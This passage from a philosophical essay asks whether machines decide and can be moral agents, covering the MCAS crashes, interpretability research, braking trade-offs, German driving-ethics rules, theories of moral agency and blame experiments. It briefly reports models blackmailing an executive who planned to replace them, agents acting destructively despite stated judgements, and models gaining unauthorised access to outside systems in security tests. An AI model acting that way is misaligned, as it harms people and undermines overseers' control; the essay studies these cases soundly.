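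Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the US regulator's agreement. In October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing then told airlines about the system. In March 2019 another false sensor reading triggered it on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157.

To the Lion Air crew, the aircraft must have seemed determined to dive. It appeared to have a plan, and they couldn't follow the mechanism, so even the improved deflationary view implies that, for them, MCAS decided to push the nose down. For the engineers who knew the rule, it decided nothing. The view also implies that there was less reason to say the same code was deciding on the second flight than on the first, because Boeing had described the system to airlines between the crashes, and that is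 hard to believe. Dennett's test gives the same answer for both flights. "It thinks the nose is too high and wants to lower it" is hardly shorter than the rule itself, so MCAS belongs with the thermostat.

The opacity also made it harder for the first crew to work out what was happening and stop it. A page in the manual would have removed that opacity, because the code was neither large nor hard to explain. Boeing later changed the rule so that MCAS compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes too steep.

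### What interpretability would change

No manual page could do the same for a large neural network. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, writes in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Interpretability researchers are trying to find out. The deflationary view implies that if they succeeded completely, people would have no more reason to say that a network decided than that MCAS did.

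But a full account of version C could also strengthen the case that it decides. Researchers might find a state that tracks whether a pedestrian is about to cross and makes the difference to the braking, as List's third condition requires. Or they might find that the network brakes for a type of shadow that happened to accompany pedestrians in its training. It would then be wrong to say that version C braked because it noticed someone stepping out. The researchers could follow the mechanism equally well in both cases, so whether to say that version C decides would depend on what they found.

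*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) provides some early evidence from language models. The researchers trained two models together. The first describes a separate model's internal activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. Training rewarded more accurate reconstructions. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, the description of its activity indicated that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers then changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, worked out the corresponding change in internal activity, and applied it to Claude. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

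The researchers looked inside and described what they found as a plan, which is a problem for anyone who expects us to drop such language once we understand the mechanism. But the wording of the descriptions is weak evidence, because the language model that wrote them was first trained on summaries of text and might use human terms whatever it was describing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions sometimes contain false details. The successful edits are stronger evidence, because they show that something present before the second line began helped to determine how it ended.

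Some of the leading interpretability teams no longer aim mainly for a complete account of how networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team long hoped to break networks into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning may reveal less. Another is the need to investigate misbehaviour, which, Lindsey notes, often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

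Others are more optimistic about the original aim. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, an image model, they found almost no understandable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that with ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) considers related work by the same company, Goodfire, to be well thought through, but points out that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs.

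An explanation of every neuron in a driving network would be extremely long. An engineer who had read all of it might still predict the car's next stop by asking whether it had noticed the child at the kerb.

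## What makes a choice a moral one

A car that notices a child at the kerb and decides to brake has not necessarily made a moral choice. On one account, which we can call the stakes account, a decision is a moral choice if the options differ in moral importance, for example because one is more likely to injure somebody. On the reasons account, it is a moral choice if the chooser is responding to moral reasons, such as the fact that somebody might get hurt.

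The two accounts can conflict. A toddler might press a red button rather than a blue one without knowing that the red one cuts off a patient's oxygen. A great deal is at stake in that choice, but the toddler responds only to the colour. A nurse may give what she believes is the last dose of a painkiller to the patient who needs it most, but the vial contains only water because of a factory error. Nothing depended on her choice, but it was still a moral one on the reasons account.

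If a braking controller decides anything at all, it easily satisfies the stakes account. Most of the dispute about machines concerns the reasons account.

### The trade-off in a braking rule

Suppose the car in the braking example can also swerve towards a barrier. Braking carries a 10% risk of seriously injuring the pedestrian and a 1% risk of seriously injuring the passenger. Swerving carries risks of 2% and 6%. If version B, the optimiser, gives the pedestrian a weight of $a$ and the passenger a weight of $b$, the costs are

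$$J(\text{brake}) = 0.10a + 0.01b, \qquad J(\text{swerve}) = 0.02a + 0.06b.$$

The car swerves when $0.08a > 0.05b$, that is, when $b/a$ is below 1.6, so it swerves if the weights are equal. Over 1,000 such emergencies, braking would injure about 100 pedestrians and 10 passengers, while swerving would injure about 20 pedestrians and 60 passengers. Swerving therefore prevents 30 injuries overall, but most of the remaining injuries are to passengers. If the manufacturer gave its customer twice the weight of a stranger, the car would brake.

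Version A follows a rule to brake and has no weights. In this emergency, the rule has the same result as an optimiser that counts an injury to the passenger at least 1.6 times as heavily as an injury to the pedestrian. If swerving exposed the passenger to a risk of only 1.5%, the optimiser would need a ratio of at least 16 to brake as well. The engineers who wrote "always brake" need not have had either number in mind.

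A company may have good reasons for a rule that keeps its cars in their lane. Risk estimates made in a fraction of a second are unreliable, and other drivers can more easily anticipate a car that stays in its lane. An optimiser could include these considerations in its cost function. The view that steering danger towards someone is worse than failing to remove it from someone else is harder to include. But a company that builds its cars on that principle has still decided who bears the risk.

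All four versions therefore contain the trade-off, but they differ in who set it, when, and whether the controller can reconsider it. Engineers set the trade-off in version A when they wrote the rule, perhaps without noticing, and in version B when they typed in the weights. For version C, the trained network, they chose how to score simulated crashes, and training produced a trade-off that nobody wrote down. They could still measure it in simulation by raising the passenger's risk from swerving until the network switched to braking. A switch at 9% would imply equal weights, and a switch at 5% would imply that the passenger counted double.

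None of these three versions can revise its trade-off while driving. Version D, which writes out reasons, might be able to if a sentence such as "the passenger is recovering from spinal surgery" changed the path it took.

### German rules on weighing lives

Germany restricts which weights a manufacturer may use. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a government-appointed panel chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, published 20 rules. They prohibit any distinction based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents, so $a$ in the notation above must be the same for a child and a pensioner.

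The rules also forbid offsetting victims against one another, although they state that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. If the pedestrian counts as uninvolved, counting the passenger double is hard to defend under this rule, but it is debatable whether leaving someone at a 10% risk amounts to sacrificing them.

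The German federal government put part of this into a 2021 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, and the resulting law took effect that July. It requires driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weight them by personal characteristics. Comenius blog's *Top priority* reports a similar ban in the EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles.

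Version A complies because it has no information about anyone's age. A learned policy could treat people differently without anyone intending it. In 2023 Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that they missed children more often than adults. A car that relied on such a detector would expose children to more risk, even if its cost function weighted everyone equally.

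The commission also thought that no one could program a choice between one human life and another in a way that was beyond ethical question. A driver who killed one person to save several would be acting unlawfully, but not necessarily culpably. Courts judge such cases afterwards, in light of the circumstances, and the commission doubted that anyone could turn those judgements into general rules in advance. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, which presents the views of the commission member Christoph Lütge, has the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". The arithmetic suggests that programmers can't avoid such decisions entirely, because even "always brake" distributes risk between people. But they can avoid favouring people because of age or sex.

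The commission put "decide" in quotation marks when it described a vehicle that has to decide between two evils. It reserved moral judgement for a responsible driver with "the moral capacity to make correct judgements", a view close to the reasons account.

### Three scales of moral agency

Some philosophers use a scale instead of a yes-or-no question. James Moor proposed four classes of ethical agent in 2006 and later summarised them in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, an article in Philosophy Now.

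- An ethical impact agent has effects that matter morally. Moor's example was the robot jockeys that replaced boys, some of them enslaved, in Qatar's camel races.
- An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into it, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount.
- An explicit ethical agent has general ethical principles, which it adjusts or interprets to fit different situations.
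- A full ethical agent, such as an adult human, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Version A is an implicit ethical agent. Version B is arguably an explicit one, because it applies a general principle, "minimise weighted harm", to situations that nobody listed. Version C is far more complex than version B but may be only an implicit agent, since it might contain nothing that represents harm. Version D is an explicit agent if the principles it writes down guide its actions.

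Some philosophers reject Moor's scale. *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016) argues that its weaker ethical agents are not agents at all. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) merges the top two classes, arguing that only something sentient could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) describes machines along two dimensions, autonomy (what a machine has the power to do) and sensitivity to ethically relevant facts. In Yale Scientific's account of Wallach's view, a hammer has neither, while a thermostat can switch on a furnace and is sensitive to temperature. An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy but little ethical sensitivity. Software that advises doctors on ethical questions has a good deal of ethical sensitivity but little autonomy.

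Wallach and Allen call a machine operationally moral when its designers have foreseen the situations it will meet and built in suitable responses. A functionally moral machine must assess such situations itself. A review of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes their view that moral agents "monitor and regulate their behavior in light of the harms" it may cause.

According to *The Conscience Of The Machine* in Philosophy Now, machines will need functional morality once their designers can no longer predict how they will respond to new inputs. But a machine can need functional morality without having it. Version C's engineers can't predict all its responses, yet the network may be sensitive only to patterns that were associated with high scores in training. Version B is more predictable, but it monitors at least the harms that people gave it terms for.

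John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a detailed form of the reasons account in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They wanted to explain why Jones is responsible in Frankfurt's example even though a hidden device would have stopped him from deciding otherwise. They argue that Jones acted from his own ordinary deliberation, which responds to reasons, and that the device never interfered with it. To test whether a process responds to reasons, they hold it fixed, change the reasons, and consider what it would then have produced.

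Fischer and Ravizza's condition for responsibility has two parts. First, the process that leads to an action must be receptive: it must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense. A driver who would slow down to avoid a £100 fine but not a £200 fine fails this part. Second, the process must be reactive: in at least one possible situation where the person has sufficient reason to act differently, it would lead her to do so for that reason. They require less reactivity than receptivity, so a weak-willed person who sees what she should do and doesn't do it can still be responsible.

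Version A responds only to the time to collision, so it would brake just as hard for a cardboard box, even with a school bus close behind the car. Version B responds sensibly to more facts, braking more gently when the car behind poses more danger, but it ignores anything that has no term in its cost function. Researchers would have to run experiments to find out what version C responds to. Version D can respond to the widest range of facts because people can give it reasons in words, but irrelevant wording may also change what it does.

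The driving models that Manalu and colleagues tested depended only weakly on their written reasons, but they may still respond to reasons. When a driver brakes for a child before putting anything into words, the child is still the driver's reason for braking.

None of these philosophers discussed the four versions, so the placements below are inferred from their definitions.

| | Moor | Wallach and Allen | Fischer and Ravizza |
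|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixed rule | Implicit | Operational | Responds to one fact |
| B: optimiser | Arguably explicit | Mostly operational | Responds to whatever has a cost term |
| C: trained network | Implicit | Needs functional morality but may lack it | Unknown without experiments |
| D: writes reasons | Explicit if its principles guide it | Partly functional | Wide but erratic |

Version B ranks above version C on Moor's scale, so even here greater complexity doesn't reliably bring a controller closer to moral agency.

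### The case against machine moral agency

Deborah Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006) argues that no machine belongs at the top of such a scale. On the traditional account she describes, a moral action needs five things: an inner mental state that includes an intention to act, an outward event, a causal link between the two, an effect in the world, and someone whom the effect can help or harm. A computer's behaviour can meet the last four. When version A brakes, something inside the car causes the braking, the braking has an effect, and the pedestrian benefits. But the car has no intention to act, which Johnson thinks must come from an agent's freedom.

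Johnson still thinks computers differ morally from natural objects such as rocks, because people create and deploy them for a purpose. Johnson calls them moral entities but not moral agents, which fits the landmine and version A well. For more complex controllers, much depends on what freedom means. If it means that nothing determined the choice in advance, people may lack it too. If a compatibilist account is right, we would need to examine a particular machine before ruling out that it is free.

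Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules for a machine to follow. The other is that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons. They compare such a machine to a racist who joins an army to kill members of a group he hates. Even if he shot only legitimate targets, most people would object to sending him.

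One reply is that the racist soldier acts for a bad reason, while a machine may act for no reason. Perhaps we object to his hatred rather than to the absence of a good motive. Nobody objects to a lock because it has no motive for keeping burglars out. Purves and colleagues could answer that killing someone is far more serious than locking them out, and that somebody should appreciate this before it happens. But the right reasons might then be those of the people who designed and deployed the machine, as they were with airbags. This is less convincing if those people never imagined the kind of situation in which the machine acts.

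Véliz makes a similar objection to rules with the example of a robot programmed not to make people cry. The rule uses crying as a stand-in for suffering, and it fails when a child needs a vaccination. An engineer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the robot will still be following a stand-in. Training does not obviously solve this, since a learned policy can also pursue a stand-in, as the agent that ran past the coin did.

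In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) doubts that machines will ever have full moral competence. Graff thinks limited moral systems may still be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity to the particular case matters less. Ordinary driving, with its published rules, might be one of these areas.

### Can something that feels nothing have moral reasons?

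Véliz's main argument concerns sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz imagines a moral zombie, which gives to charity, keeps promises and sometimes betrays people, but feels nothing. If someone asks the zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that her pain was its reason for moving, because it has never felt pain and doesn't understand what she means.

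1. To act for moral reasons, one must value something, such as other people's freedom from pain.
2. Nothing can value anything unless it can feel.
3. Algorithms don't feel, so they can't act for moral reasons.

Véliz admits that nobody can prove step 3, but thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that an algorithm feels. The dispute is mostly about step 2. People with a rare condition that prevents them from feeling physical pain can still understand that they shouldn't hurt others. Véliz can accept this, because such people do feel grief, fear and pleasure, and Véliz holds that we can sympathise with kinds of pain we haven't felt.

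Véliz uses psychopaths, who can discuss moral arguments without remorse or sympathy, to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral agency. But psychopaths can feel pleasure and pain and still lack concern for others, so sentience isn't enough to produce that concern. The main question is whether concern requires feeling at all. Someone who thinks that caring about a thing consists in noticing threats to it, giving up other goals to protect it and trying again after failure will see no reason why a machine couldn't care. But those who agree with David Hume that only feelings can move us to act will say that doing these things isn't enough to count as caring.

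Véliz also worries that if we call algorithms moral agents, the people who build them will escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful with the term, but it isn't evidence about whether algorithms are moral agents. The worry also assumes a fixed amount of blame to share out, but when an employee breaks the law on a manager's orders, we can blame both.

People now routinely change what language models do by giving them reasons in a prompt, so one of Véliz's claims has dated. Véliz wrote in 2021 that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it. Véliz could reply that a prompt is just another kind of instruction. To answer that, we would need to know whether the models treat good reasons differently from bad ones.

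### Do language models act on the moral reasons they state?

A language model can give an acceptable answer to a moral question without basing it on the considerations that make it acceptable. Researchers call giving acceptable answers moral performance, and giving them on the basis of the relevant considerations moral competence. In a February 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors called the difficulty of telling the two apart the "facsimile problem", because a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it.

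One approach is to check whether a model's reasons match its choices. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues gave 13 models six dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Other language models then sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% of typical human answers.

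The models' choices were mostly consistent with their reasons, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to give high-stage arguments for choices that fitted a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it.

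Their evidence for the mismatch is weaker than it looks, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasoning, not choices. People at the same stage can disagree about whether to steal the drug, so a choice probably doesn't belong to a stage at all. A good match wouldn't prove much either, since a model might choose an answer first and then produce reasons to fit it. *OMIT the Action* (2026) found signs of this when it tested whether models preferred not to act however a dilemma was framed. Some prompts that called for reasoning made this preference more common, possibly because the models were rationalising a preference they had already expressed.

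Another approach is to grade the reasoning itself. *MoReBench* (2025) uses criteria that people wrote for each moral case, such as whether a response identifies the key moral considerations, notes where they conflict and avoids unwarranted assumptions. A high score would show that a model can produce good moral reasoning, but not that the reasoning determined its choice. Changing the reasons and seeing whether the choice changes too would test this more directly, and is close to the test Fischer and Ravizza propose.

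Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, as *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) did for a small model on 54 moral prompts, using automatic descriptions to identify activity related to ethics. Finding such activity doesn't show that it affected the model's answers. To test that, the researchers would have had to change the activity and see whether the answers changed. Nor would finding little of it show that ethics played a small part, because moral reasoning could be spread across activity labeled as something else.

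A model's answers can also change when its reasons should stay the same. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) asked models to apply one ethical stance to scenarios that differed only slightly, and found that they contradicted their earlier judgements. Kasat and colleagues found that models' style of argument was almost mechanically consistent from one dilemma to the next, but this is compatible with the first result because a model can argue in the same style while its verdict changes. Contradictory verdicts still count against receptivity, which requires a pattern that makes sense.

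The most serious evidence comes from models that act. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models control of email at a fictional company that planned to replace them. Some models blackmailed the executive responsible after noting in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares a model's judgment, as an observer, of what would be right in a scenario with what the model then does as the agent in a matching one. It calls the difference the judgment-action gap. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that such gaps widen sharply when models work as autonomous agents, and that models that score well on tests of moral judgment can still act destructively.

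People also fail to act on their principles, and they invent reasons. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed some of people's answers to a survey on moral questions. Many didn't notice and argued for the opposite of what they had said. So a gap between stated reasons and behaviour doesn't by itself disqualify a machine from being a moral agent. A person who knows that blackmail is wrong and does it anyway is still a moral agent. To say the same of a language model, we would need to know that its statement "this is unethical" expressed a judgement and wasn't just a sentence that often appears in such stories. The experiments so far don't settle this.

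### What "reckless" attributes to a model

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. It described their behaviour as reckless, meaning that they tended to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. When Anthropic edited the evidence available to the models, one became much less likely to continue after seeing signs that nobody had authorised its actions, while another generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous.

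Recklessness defined this way is a pattern of behaviour, so calling a model reckless doesn't require attributing any mental state to it. In criminal law, being reckless usually means being aware of a serious risk and taking it anyway. Applying that meaning to a model requires a claim about what it believed. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said they believed.

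An intermediate meaning of "reckless" depends on whether something can respond to reasons (reasons-responsiveness). A landmine that kills a child isn't reckless, because no warning could have changed what it did. A model that stops when it learns that nobody has authorised its actions can respond to that kind of reason, so if it ignores weaker signs that they are unauthorised, "reckless" describes it better than it describes the landmine. Véliz would still deny that the model understood why the harm mattered.

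## How people assign decisions and blame to machines

Anthropic's researchers had transcripts and follow-up tests when they called a model reckless, but most people who judge a machine have only a short account of what happened. Psychologists recreate this situation with vignettes, which are brief invented stories. They change a detail between versions, give each version to a different group, and ask readers to rate how much blame each party deserves. If a detail changes the ratings, people may also rely on it when they say that a machine decided something, though this inference is loose because the experiments mostly ask about blame.

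### Who chose the goal and the method

People blame a robot more if they think it was acting on its own. Shipman's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* describes a 2019 experiment at North Carolina State University in which 164 people read about robots and humans making errors at work. They blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as they blamed the human, but blamed a non-autonomous one only slightly more than the surroundings. The experiment didn't distinguish robots that choose their own goals from robots that only choose how to reach them.

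Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied whether the user or the AI chose the goal and the method. About 160 people in Britain and the United States read that a powerful AI had hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. In one version, Brown told the AI to make money by breaking into the accounts. In another, he asked only for money, quickly, and the AI chose to hack. In the third, he mentioned wanting funds for a political campaign, and the AI formed its own aim of gaining influence and stole the money to further it. Participants rated how much each party was to blame, from 0 to 100.

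| What the AI chose | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the means | 47 | 87 |
| The means | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the means | 73 | 49 |

The three versions differed in how much the user left open, which is close to discretion. The AI was equally capable in all three, so it had the same number of outputs available. In a smaller study that used only the second version, 20% of readers' explanations mentioned the AI's autonomy and 6% mentioned its capabilities.

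Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the means made no difference to the ratings. This is surprising if freedom over goals matters more to moral choice than freedom over means. But an AI that chooses to rob a bank has already chosen something that harms people, whatever the money is for, so the result might be different if the means were harmless.

The versions also differ in more than the AI's freedom. In the first, Brown is "malicious" and orders a crime, which could by itself explain his 87 points. In the second, readers are told that the AI "ultimately decided, autonomously" to hack the accounts, which is the description the experiment might have been testing. A cleaner test would have Brown order a theft in every version and vary only his instructions for carrying it out.

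Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that 160 new readers judged an AI that gave instructions to a human.

| What happened | Blame for whoever gave the instruction | Blame for whoever did the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 57 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 26 | 94 |

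The human got more blame than the AI in every matching role. The gap was 40 points for carrying out an order to hack but only 20 for choosing to hack, so readers treated the AI most like a person when the decision was its own. Carro and Lagnado suggest that readers see an AI as less free to depart from its instructions, whereas a person who obeys an illegal order probably shares the intention behind it. Language models often refuse such requests, so readers who assume that an AI has to obey may be wrong.

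How much readers blamed Brown also depended on how the story described the AI. In a later study, the AI consisted of a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. When Brown asked only for money, readers gave the language model 70 points of blame and the tool 79, and Brown's blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had done exactly the same thing as before. Readers rated each party on its own scale, so they didn't have to divide a fixed amount of blame.

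### Calling it a robot, or calling it AI

Changing only what a machine is called can change how people judge it. For *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023), 145 people each read eight short accident reports. In one, a metal rod moving along a production line pierced a worker's shoulder. Some readers learned that "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, and others that "a fabrication machine" was.

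On seven-point scales, readers gave the device 0.27 points more agency (capacities such as self-control) and 0.29 points more blame when it was called a robot rather than a machine. They blamed the manager responsible for safety about equally in both cases. In a second study, with 143 people, the differences were 0.30 for agency and 0.35 for blame. These readers blamed the device more when it was called a robot, even though they rated its ability to feel close to zero under both names. Véliz, by contrast, argues that nothing can be a moral agent unless it can feel.

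The differences are small, and the blame score partly measured causation, because one of the three statements it averaged was that the device had caused the accident. Someone can agree that a falling roof tile caused an accident without blaming the tile. Readers may also have inferred different facts from the labels. A "fabrication machine" might have an operator at the controls, while an "autonomous robot" presumably doesn't, so it would be reasonable to judge them differently.

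In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) looked at a simpler device, a system that warns a driver of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. In the main study, 746 people read that the system was either on or off, and that the car either crashed or didn't. They then rated, from −100 to 100, how far they agreed that the driver and the system were responsible.

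When there was a crash, the AI system scored 47 points higher if it was active than if it was inactive, and the driver scored 28 points lower. Another 194 people read the same crash story without any mention of AI. In their ratings, switching the system on lowered the driver's score by 17 points and the system's by 14, but neither change was statistically significant in the main analysis. Mentioning AI therefore seems to have greatly changed how people judged the device, but perhaps not changed much how they judged the driver, since drops of 28 and 17 points are fairly close. These results come from two separate studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

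Readers described both kinds of system as tools. Whether the AI spoke or vibrated made no difference, which suggests that a human-sounding voice wasn't the cause. They also gave the AI much more credit for an avoided crash than blame for an actual one, a difference of 86 points. Longin and colleagues find it contradictory to hold a tool responsible, but people may call a system responsible without meaning that it made a choice, just as a coach can credit a new pair of running shoes for a record.

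### Explaining the machine's output

If people say "it decided" only when they can't follow a mechanism, an explanation should change how they judge a machine. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested something close to this in three studies with 1,153 people. In the first, an AI system rejected a woman for a job as a software developer. In different versions, it gave no explanation or one of two reasons: she lacked the necessary experience, or she was a woman. In the other two studies, a hospital's AI system classified a patient as non-critical, and in some versions the patient then died.

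Across the three studies, giving an explanation didn't change how much people blamed the AI system, its developer or the organisation using it. This counts only weakly against the deflationary view, because an explanation like "She lacked experience" gives a reason for the output but doesn't explain how the software produced it. To test the view properly, an experimenter would have to teach people how a system works, step by step, and then ask them whether it made a decision.

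When the system's explanation cited sex or race, people blamed the developer more and the user somewhat more, but their blame for the system itself hardly changed. If a human recruiter said she had rejected someone for being a woman, most people would blame the recruiter. With the AI, readers seem to have taken the stated reason as evidence about the people who built it. This counts against the idea that they saw the AI as acting for its own reasons.

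### Learned or programmed

Few experiments directly compare learned behaviour with hand-written behaviour. The third study by Lima and colleagues, with 538 people, comes closest. Some participants read that the hospital's system had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. The others read nothing about where its behaviour came from.

Telling readers that the system learns made no significant difference to blame, but the study can't show that learning is irrelevant. Lima and colleagues also asked how far the developer had programmed and controlled the decision, and readers who were told about learning gave almost the same answers as those who weren't. Readers may have assumed that such systems learn, or thought that somebody still programmed the system, whatever it learns. No group read that engineers had written the rules by hand, so the study compared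 descriptions that mentioned learning with descriptions that didn't.

People's explanations of their ratings provide indirect evidence. Lima and colleagues sorted these explanations into types and compared them with blame on a scale from 0 to 6. The 443 people who mentioned programming, for instance that the system "was just acting based on how it was programmed", blamed the AI about one point less than others did and the developer about half a point more. The 174 who objected to blaming software at all blamed the AI 1.4 points less, and the 417 who stressed the machine's own role blamed it 1.8 points more. A statistical model that included these explanations accounted for 44% of the variation in blame for the AI, compared with 3% without them.

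People who see a machine's behaviour as programmed tend to excuse the machine. But someone who has to explain a low score they just gave a machine may mention programming because it is an obvious reason to give. An experiment could avoid this problem by having people read about a collision-avoidance system that gives the same instructions in every version of the description. The versions would differ only in whether engineers wrote the system's rules or it learned them. The experiment would also have to check that readers believed the description.

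### A threshold in people's judgements

Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, tried to find the level of sophistication at which people begin to treat a machine as a moral agent. They told 347 people about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a company. Jarvis is aware of a 20% chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway. There were three versions of the robot:

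- The simplest has concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but none of pollution or human health.
- The middle version has those missing concepts too, can converse, and forms hypotheses about what people are thinking, an ability known as theory of mind.
- The most sophisticated also has something like emotions. For instance, it learns what distress is by associating it with a low battery.

Readers rated the middle robot as much more reckless than the simplest one, and blamed it more. Adding emotions did not significantly raise either rating. Kneer and Stuart conclude that theory of mind is the threshold for blame.

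The experiment doesn't establish that, because the middle robot gained several abilities at once. The concept of pollution alone might have been enough. The story says that even the simplest robot knows it is risking pollution, but readers may have found that impossible to believe of a robot that lacks the concept. Three versions are also too few to distinguish a threshold from a steep but gradual rise. Complexity in general doesn't explain the ratings, since the emotional robot was the most complex of the three and readers didn't blame it significantly more than the middle one.

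In their third study, Dawtry and Callan also varied a robot's sophistication, this time asking 282 people about a military robot whose gunfire led to a girl's death. The more sophisticated robot had better sensors and less human oversight. On average, participants rated its blame at 3.5 out of 7 and the simpler robot's at 3.0, both below the midpoint. They rated the commanding officer's blame at 5.0 in both cases.

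The two experiments gave different results on whether people blame the humans less when the machine is more sophisticated. Dawtry and Callan found no such effect for the officer or the robot's operator. In Kneer and Stuart's experiment, the company seemed to get less blame when its robot was more sophisticated, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. The company's choice also differed from the officer's. Putting a robot that has no concept of pollution in charge of fertiliser is careless in itself, so a company with a better robot may have been blamed less because it had done less wrong.

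### Do people mean it literally?

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) also examined what people think a machine knows. They told 513 people a similar story in which Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot. Jarvis either knew or didn't know that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater. Then either a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted it and nobody did.

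Knowledge made by far the biggest difference. Readers blamed all three kinds of Jarvis more if Jarvis had known about the pollution. The kind of agent had no significant overall effect on how much knowledge or desire readers attributed to Jarvis. On average, they rated their agreement that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the water below the midpoint in every condition, for the human as well as the robot. But they blamed the robot somewhat less than the human in most conditions.

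Stuart and Kneer tested whether people who say that a robot "knows" something are speaking figuratively, as a driver does when saying that the car knows it needs petrol. They asked readers how far they agreed with four statements: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. If readers were speaking figuratively, they should have preferred the second or third statement for the robot. They didn't, and Stuart and Kneer suggest taking the attributions literally.

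There are two reasons to doubt this. In half the versions, the story says that Jarvis "knows this", so a reader who agrees may only be repeating it. Readers also accepted the statement in quotation marks about as readily for the human as for the robot. It would be odd to think that a human employee only "knew" about the pollution, so many readers probably ignored the quotation marks. If so, the test couldn't have detected whether they meant "knew" as a metaphor.

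The story also describes the robot as able to "take his own decisions", and participants had no chance to dispute that. The experiment therefore shows that people will blame a robot if they accept that it knows things and makes decisions, but not that they would have described it that way themselves.

Stuart and Kneer were surprised to find that readers blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Perhaps a real harm makes people look for a human who can be held responsible. But the pattern may not be reliable, since it did not reappear in the experiment on the robot's sophistication, which used almost the same story.

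### Why studies of shared control disagree

Experiments disagree about whether people blame machines less or more than humans. The best-known finding that they blame machines less comes from Awad et al. (2020), who used stories about a car with two drivers, one in charge and one ready to step in. Either driver can be a human or a machine. In each story, the car kills a pedestrian.

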